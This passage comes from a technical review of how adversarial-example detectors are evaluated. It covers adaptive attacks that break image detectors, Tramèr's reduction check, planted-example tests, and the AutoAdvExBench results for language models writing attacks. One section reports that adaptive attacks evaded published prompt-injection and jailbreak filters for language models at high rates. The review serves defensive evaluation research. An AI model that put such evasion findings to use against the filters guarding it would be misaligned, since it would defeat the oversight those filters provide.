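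| Sensitivity inconsistency | Selective | 91.1 | 49.1 | 100 | 88.6 |
| Steganalysis | Orthogonal | 98.8 | 54 | 100 | 62 |

At the larger budget, every detector failed completely at an FPR of 5%. Even at an FPR of 50%, a defender would have stopped fewer than 40% of the best attacks. The claim of 0% accuracy and 0% detection in the paper's summary holds only at this budget. At a budget of 0.01, dense-layer analysis still stopped 17% of the selective attacks.

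Neither attack was always better. Against dense-layer analysis with the smaller budget, the orthogonal attack succeeded 37.4% of the time and the selective attack 83%. Against honeypots at an FPR of 50%, the orthogonal attack did much better. An evaluator who ran only the orthogonal attack would have reported that dense-layer analysis stopped most attacks.

A weak attack can also make the honeypot defence look stronger than it is. When Bryniarski and colleagues ran the fast gradient sign method against it, the detector's AUC was 0.994. The defence detects attacks that follow a weakness planted in the model, and a simple attack does nothing to avoid that weakness.

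The size of the gaps is less certain than the re-measured results. Bryniarski and colleagues use an asterisk to mark the original success rates for dense-layer analysis and sensitivity inconsistency as upper limits. These rates are best read as approximations, because the metrics quoted from the original papers don't imply limits that low. A detector with an AUC of 0.95 could catch no attacks at an FPR of 5%, and one with 73.9% accuracy on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images could miss up to 52% of the attacks.

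The honeypot results are inconsistent too. The attack success rate is above 99.9% in the paper's text, even at an FPR of 50%, but 93% and 92% in its table. Even the lower figures are high enough to rule out the defence.

The steganalysis result is the hardest to interpret because Bryniarski and colleagues rewrote the detector and replaced its final stage, a combination of many simple classifiers, with a small neural network that gradient attacks can handle. They also tested only the simpler of the original paper's two sets of pixel statistics. Their result shows that those statistics don't reliably reveal adversarial images, but it is weaker evidence about the complete published detector. For honeypots and dense-layer analysis, they used the original trained models, and the developers confirmed that the adversarial images evaded detection.

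### BEYOND and other recent detectors

BEYOND compares an image with altered copies of itself, using a separate network trained without labels to represent images. Yun and colleagues measured its AUC on CIFAR-10 at between 0.989 and 0.993 against five attacks that were not designed to evade it. The next table gives the system robust accuracy, in per cent, of BEYOND and of Yun and colleagues' own detector under the orthogonal attack.

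| Detector | 5% FPR, budget 0.01 | 50% FPR, budget 0.01 | 5% FPR, budget 8/255 | 50% FPR, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEYOND | 88.4 | 98.8 | 13.8 | 48.2 |
| Yun and colleagues' detector | 75.4 | 99.6 | 33.7 | 80.8 |

BEYOND performed well with the smaller budget but very poorly with the larger one. Which detector looks better at an FPR of 5% also depends on the budget, so a paper that reported only one budget could truthfully present either detector as the more robust.

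The 88.4% for BEYOND may be too high. In the same comparison, dense-layer analysis has a robust accuracy of 62.6% with a budget of 0.01, which matches its 2021 result under the orthogonal attack. The selective attack had reduced it to 17%. Yun and colleagues seem to have taken the older detectors' results from the 2021 paper and included only those for the orthogonal attack. If nobody ran the selective attack on BEYOND, its robustness could be overstated in the same way. BEYOND's figures may also come from its developers, in which case they are not an independent re-test.

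At an FPR of 25%, BEYOND's robust accuracy under an attack that accounts for the detector was 19.5% with an ordinary classifier and 93.2% with an adversarially trained one. Yun and colleagues' detector also improved when paired with an adversarially trained classifier, so much of the gain probably comes from the classifier. As with that detector, the higher figure is best read as an upper limit.

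Some detectors fail even when the attacker knows nothing about them. Local intrinsic dimensionality, also one of GeoDetect's scores, has been used as a detector trained on adversarial images. Yun and colleagues report that on ImageNet its AUC against projected gradient descent was 0.981 when the training data included that attack and 0.526 when it didn't. On CIFAR-10 the AUC was 0.680 with the attack in training and 0.613 without it. The latent neighbourhood graph, which compares an image with similar reference images, fell from 0.914 to 0.631 in the same test. A paper that trains and tests a detector on one attack may therefore measure little more than how well the detector recognizes that attack.

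The verifier that Vashagh and Razavi-Far proposed in 2026 partly withstood their own L-infinity attacks but gave almost no protection against L2 attacks on two of the three datasets. In *GraphRectify* (2026), they also proposed a way to move a detector from one classifier to another, and tested it with four attacks that target the classifier and detector together. Their main claim is that the transferred detector has a higher overall AUC than one trained from scratch. This supports reusing a detector, but it doesn't show what share of attacks either detector would stop at a usable FPR.

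*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a detector that appeared to survive an adaptive attack because of a calibration mistake. The attacks changed images much more than usual, with an L2 norm of about 12 on CIFAR-10. The detector, which measures distances separately for each class, flagged every adaptive image at every attack setting. But its threshold had been set on the same images used to fit it, and its FPR on new clean images was 77%. After all the detectors were recalibrated on separate images, none of the distance-based detectors tested resisted an attacker who knew which one was in use.

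### Filters for language models

Researchers have found similar failures in defences for language models. Some of these defences look for prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page), and others look for jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions). *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarizes two re-tests. Zhan and colleagues attacked eight published defences against hidden instructions and got past all of them, with success rates above 50%. Nasr and colleagues reported success rates above 90% against twelve published defences. These summary figures don't include false-positive rates, so we can't tell from them whether a stricter filter would have stopped more attacks without rejecting too many harmless inputs.

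*Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that a detector that does 10% better on a fixed set of attacks is usually no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. It proposes combining detectors that rely on different kinds of evidence, so that an attacker has to evade all of them at once. He et al. tested a similar idea on images and found that combining three detectors made the attack only moderately harder. Those detectors had overlapping weaknesses, so the result doesn't rule out a better combination, but it does mean that evaluators should attack the whole combination directly instead of inferring its strength from its parts.

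*Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines jailbreak detectors under easier conditions. The attacker submits published jailbreaks without trying to evade the detector, while the defender accepts an FPR of 5% or 1%. The study also checks whether a threshold set on a curated set of harmless prompts still works on prompts more like those a real system receives. A detector that fails this test is unreliable even against copied attacks, but passing it doesn't show how the detector would perform against an attacker who adapts.

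## Checking whether a claimed detection result is plausible

Breaking a detector takes skill and time, and usually happens after the paper is published. Two checks can raise doubts sooner. The first compares the paper's published error rates with what the best robust classifiers achieve. The second tests whether the paper's own attack can find an adversarial example that the evaluator has planted.

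### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr proved in 2022 that, if computing time doesn't matter, a claim of 90% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 is equivalent to a claim of 90% robust accuracy for a classifier at 4/255. For the detector, rejecting an altered image counts as a success. The best classifier trained without extra data then reached about 79% at 4/255, so specialists would have doubted the classifier claim. They would have found the detector claim harder to judge, because most researchers thought detection was easier than classification.

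His theorem concerns R(F), the robust risk with detection of a system F at budget ε. This measure counts it as an error when F rejects an unaltered image, but not when F rejects an altered one. One can build from F a classifier C that never rejects and whose robust error at budget ε/2 is at most R(F). C also makes no more errors than F on unaltered images, if F's rejections count as errors.

Given an image z, which an attacker may have altered, C works as follows:

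1. Run F on z. If F returns a label, return the same label.
2. If F rejects z, search the images within ε/2 of z for one that F accepts, and return its label.
3. If F rejects them all, return a random label.

To see why this works, take an original image x with label y on which F is robust. The attacker sends some z within ε/2 of x. If F accepts z, the label must be y, because z is within ε of x. If F rejects z, the search in step 2 will find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and F accepts x. Whichever accepted image w the search finds first,

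‖w − x‖ ≤ ‖w − z‖ + ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

By the triangle inequality, w is also within ε of x, so F must label it y. C therefore correctly labels every altered version of x within ε/2, and it can fail only on images where F fails too.

Tramèr compares the construction to an error-correcting code. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". Turning one message into the other takes three flipped bits, so the receiver can detect one or two errors. The receiver can also correct a single error by choosing the nearer message, since 010 is closer to 000 than to 111. In the theorem, unaltered images correspond to valid messages and the attacker's changes to flipped bits.

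A similar argument works in reverse, turning a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector searches within ε/2 of each incoming image for another image that the classifier labels differently, and rejects the incoming image if it finds one. An attacker who moves an image by up to ε can't get a wrong label accepted, because the point halfway between the original and the altered image is within ε/2 of both and would need both the correct label and the wrong one. The detector also rejects unaltered images that lie close to a decision boundary, so its accuracy on unaltered images is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

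Together, the two results mean that letting a model reject inputs at most doubles the perturbation budget it can withstand, again ignoring computing time. Neither construction needs new training data, since both take a trained model and change only how it handles each image.

### Computing the implied accuracy

Few papers report R(F), but many report rates that put a limit on it. An image can count as a failure for three reasons: the classifier mislabels the original, the detector flags the original, or an altered version gets a wrong label and passes. The share of images with at least one of these problems can't exceed the sum of the three shares, so

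R(F) ≤ FPR + false-negative rate + clean error

This is called a union bound, and it counts an image twice if the image fails for two reasons. In the earlier invented example with a robust risk of 54.5%, adding up the three kinds of failure gives 565 images per 1,000 instead of 545, because 20 images were both rejected in their original form and vulnerable to the attack. The bound therefore understates how strong a detector's claim is.

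The false-negative rate in the formula is measured on the paper's own attacks, so the result is the risk that the paper implicitly claims. The true risk may be much higher. If the paper gives a full ROC curve, the false-positive and false-negative rates can come from any point on it, and the point where their sum is smallest gives the tightest bound.

One of Tramèr's examples is a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, published in 2021. It had a false-negative rate of at most 19% at an FPR of at most 20%, under an adaptive attack with an L2 budget of 4. The classifier's clean error was 5%. The implied robust accuracy is therefore at least

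1 − (20% + 19% + 5%) = 56%

If the claimed detection result is right, a slow classifier exists with 56% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10%.

He left out detectors whose papers report only an AUC, because he could not derive a useful bound from it. A very high AUC does limit the risk, though. Choosing an FPR of α = √(1 − AUC) in the earlier lower bound on the detection rate, 1 − (1 − AUC)/α, gives

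implied robust accuracy ≥ 1 − 2√(1 − AUC) − clean error

With a clean error of 5%, an AUC of 0.90 implies a robust accuracy of at least 32%, which could be unremarkable. An AUC of 0.99 implies at least 75%. A reader could check a claimed AUC that high if the paper states the attacker's budget and calculates the AUC on images that fooled the classifier.

### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors, two of them on two datasets each. The table names each detector by its authors' surnames. Roth's is the odds test, Xu's is feature squeezing, Yu's is the one with noise and step-count checks, and Ma's 2018 detector uses local intrinsic dimensionality. The last two columns refer to half the detector's budget.

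| Dataset | Detector | Detector's budget | Implied accuracy (at least) | Best classifier, about 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Grosse (2017) | L-infinity 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| MNIST | Ma (2018) | L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| MNIST | Raghuram (2021) | L2 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yin (2020) | L2 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feinman (2017) | L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Miller (2019) | L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
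| CIFAR-10 | Raghuram (2021) | L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ma and Liu (2019) | L-infinity 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Roth (2019) | L-infinity 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lee (2018) | L-infinity 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | Li (2019) | L-infinity 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | Xu (2018) | L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| ImageNet | Ma and Liu (2019) | L-infinity 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| ImageNet | Jha (2019) | L-infinity 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
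| ImageNet | Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) | L-infinity 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | Yu (2019) | L-infinity 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

Twelve of the 14 detection results, all but Roth's and Jha's, imply a classifier more robust than any then known, yet none of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr compares this to a warning sign that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested for mathematical proofs. A proof is suspect if its method would also prove something much stronger that the authors never mention.

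A detector can pass this check without being robust. Roth's odds test passed comfortably, even though Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero. The check can only identify implausibly strong claims, and a modest claim can also be false.

Some of the comparisons are approximate. Feinman's budget of 2.7 matches the mean change that one attack made in the original paper, so individual changes could be larger. Tramèr appears to have used one CIFAR-10 network for all the L2 budgets, and a network trained for a budget of 2 might have scored more than 10%. But he attacked each classifier with a single method instead of the full AutoAttack. A weaker attack makes a classifier look more robust, which made it harder for a detector to exceed the comparison figure.

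### The verdicts with newer classifiers

Classifiers have improved since then. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests published classifiers with AutoAttack. A leading CIFAR-10 entry has 73.71% robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly.

This doesn't change any of the four CIFAR-10 verdicts for L-infinity attacks:

- Lee's detector implies 81% at 10/255 and Li's implies 80% at 13/255. Robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so no classifier that scores 73.71% or less at 8/255 can match either.
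- Ma and Liu's implies 96% at 2/255, which is more than the leading network achieves without any attack.
- Roth's implies 66% at 4/255, which was plausible before and still is.

The other rows are harder to update. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust classifiers with ordinary ones, RobustBench's other settings include an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and an L-infinity budget of 4/255 on ImageNet. The detectors in the table have to be compared at L2 budgets between 0.85 and 2 on CIFAR-10, and at other budgets on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 entries also stop in 2024. Yu's verdict is the most likely to have changed, since a gain of two points at 13/255 would reverse it. Feinman's gap of seven points is also small. The count of 12 may be slightly out of date, but gaps of more than 40 points, such as Miller's, would take far more progress to close.

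### Objections to the reduction

One objection is that the classifier in the theorem is far too slow to use. For a CIFAR-10 image, Step 2 searches a region with 3,072 dimensions, and no known method can do this reliably for a neural network. Perhaps a classifier with unlimited time could easily be much more robust than the ones people build, in which case a strong detector would not be surprising.

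Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use extra computing time to make classifiers more robust, and that the limiting factor seems to be data. Adversarially trained classifiers can already label 100% of the altered CIFAR-10 training images correctly, and their errors are on new images. For one artificial task, researchers have proved that a more robust classifier needs more training examples, however much computation it uses. The classifier in Tramèr's theorem also has unlimited time only for labeling images, not for training, where extra time seems more likely to help.

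This reply is reasonable but not conclusive. Tramèr acknowledges that on some contrived datasets, only a very slow classifier can be robust. The leading RobustBench network was trained on 300 million synthetic images, which the leaderboard doesn't count as extra data. This suggests that computation can partly make up for a shortage of real photographs. Failing the check is therefore a reason to test a detector much harder, but it doesn't prove the claim false.

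A second objection is that most of the 14 papers only showed that their detectors catch certain fixed attacks, while Tramèr's calculation treats their results as claims about every attack within the budget. The theorem doesn't contradict a claim limited to those fixed attacks. Tramèr answers that the papers conclude that their detectors are robust in general, and he tests that broader claim. The objection also doesn't explain the result from Raghuram and colleagues, who did use an adaptive attack, though probably one that was too weak.

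The theorem doesn't cover patch attacks. Its proof needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and patch size doesn't. Suppose an attacker covers an 8 × 8 square in one corner of a CIFAR-10 picture, and then another in the opposite corner. Each patch has 64 pixels, so the inequality would allow a combined size of at most 128, but the smallest square that covers both is the entire picture, with 1,024 pixels. Counting altered pixels wherever they are would restore the inequality, but it would also allow scattered changes, which is a different attack. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar theorem holds for patches, so nobody can use this check on a patch detector.

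### Certified detectors

Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no attack within the budget can succeed on a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the proof holds. A weak attack can't inflate certified accuracy, so these figures show how much rejection helps when robustness isn't overstated.

On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues reached 39% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues reached 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the classifier reached 33% at 8/255 and the detector reached 32% at 16/255. The detector covers about twice the budget at nearly the same accuracy, as the theorem would suggest, and it runs at a practical speed.

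Tramèr points out that the theorem is less informative for certified detectors. Unlimited computing time clearly helps with certification, since a slow program could in principle check every image within the budget, so a certified detector that did much better than the classifiers would have been less suspicious. The close match is still some evidence that allowing a defense to reject inputs roughly doubles the perturbation budget it can handle in practice, although the evidence comes from two budgets on one dataset.

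### Planting an adversarial example

When an attack finds no adversarial examples, either the defence is robust or the attack is weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test to tell which. The test changes the defence so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then runs the original attack on the changed defence. If the attack still finds none, it gives no reason to trust the original result.

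For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Draw 999 random images from inside the budget and one from its very edge.
2. Run them all through the defended network, up to but not including its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with only two labels. It must give one label to the original and the 999 inner images, and the other to the image at the edge.
4. Attack the new network, starting from the original image, with exactly the method that the paper used.

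The image at the edge is within the budget and has a different label from the original, so it is an adversarial example. The earlier layers stay the same, so anything in them that hides the gradient from an attack will hide it here too. The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds any adversarial example. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images and required a score of at least 95%.

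Passing a test that is too easy doesn't show that an attack works well. The evaluator therefore also tries up to 400 random changes to each image. If these do about as well as the real attack, the attack's good score means little. The evaluator can make the test harder by using more inner images, or by moving the new layer's decision boundary closer to the planted example so that fewer images count as adversarial. The recommended procedure is to start with the hardest version and ease it until the attack passes. The attack fails if it never passes, or if it passes only when random changes do as well.

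The test needs two versions when a defense includes a detector. In the regular version, the planted example must also pass the detector, so the evaluator draws edge images until the detector accepts one. But the detector may accept nearly all images in this artificial problem, in which case an attack that ignores it could still succeed. The inverted version swaps the detector's decisions, so the attack must find an image that the detector would normally flag. An adequate attack must pass both versions. An attack that ignores the detector may happen to produce accepted or flagged images, but it can't reliably produce whichever kind the test requires.

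### What the test caught

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 peer-reviewed defences, three of which were detectors. Stronger attacks had already broken 11 of them, and the team broke the other two. The attack used in each defence's original evaluation failed the test for 11 of the 13, including all three detectors.

One of the three was *ML-LOO*, whose developers had reported detection rates at several FPRs but used an attack that ignored the detector. That attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack that fooled the classifier while imitating the internal values of an ordinary image scored 0.99, and it cut the reported robust accuracy from 99% to below 12% at an FPR of 5%.

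The other newly broken defence had no detector. Its original attack scored 0.04, although every test image had an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation. The score was low because a programming mistake let some of the network's internal averages keep changing during the attack. Fixing the mistake and raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 75 produced a perfect score and reduced robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

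The planted-example test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluation code gave it the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct one, so on some images the attack corrected the classifier's mistake. The test can't detect this error because the two labels are always the same in its artificial problem. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so an evaluator should have recognized that the test was too easy.

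The test rejected 11 of the 13 original evaluations, which is a good result from a small sample. All 13 were flawed, so the result doesn't show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation. The improved attacks give some indication, as nine passed and four failed, including the attack of Bryniarski and colleagues on the honeypot defence. Those four still broke their targets. A low score undermines only a claim that a defence is robust, because an adversarial example proves weakness however poor the method that found it. The four failures suggest that even stronger attacks exist.

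The test is easiest to apply to networks with an ordinary last layer. A defence that labels images by comparing them with stored examples, for instance, needs its own version of the test.

### Simple warning signs

Some problems are visible without any special test. If an attack with an unlimited budget levels off below 100% joint success, the attack itself is flawed, because the attacker could replace the picture with an ordinary one from another class that the detector accepts.

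The same reasoning can show that a perturbation budget is too large for the claimed result. On MNIST, Raghuram and colleagues reported a false-negative rate of at most 5% at an FPR of at most 20%, with an L2 budget of 8.9. Tramèr points out that this budget is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. For many images, the attacker could submit that other digit instead, and the detector would accept about 80% of these substitutes. An attack that gets past the detector 5% of the time is therefore weaker than this substitution, which requires no knowledge of the detector.

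A gradient attack that does no better than random changes is also suspect, and so is an adaptive attack that does worse than an ordinary one, as happened in some of the GeoDetect tests. *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced the leaderboard, proposes a flag for entries where AutoAttack may be unreliable and invites researchers to attack them in other ways. One such attempt lowered the robust accuracy of the second-placed CIFAR-10 entry from 75.28% to 73.10%. An attack may still be weak without showing any of these signs, since they reveal only the more obvious failures.

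### Automated attacks

Language models can now write some adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues thought in 2020 nobody could automate. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave models the code of published image defences, including some detectors, and asked them to produce adversarial examples. An attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images. The benchmark has 51 defences in their original research code and 24 rewritten as teaching exercises.

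| Attacker | Exercises broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |

These are the final figures in *AutoAdvExBench*, and newer models may do better. Even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%. For example, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept slightly more than half of its ordinary accuracy under their strongest attack, so it would count as unbroken.
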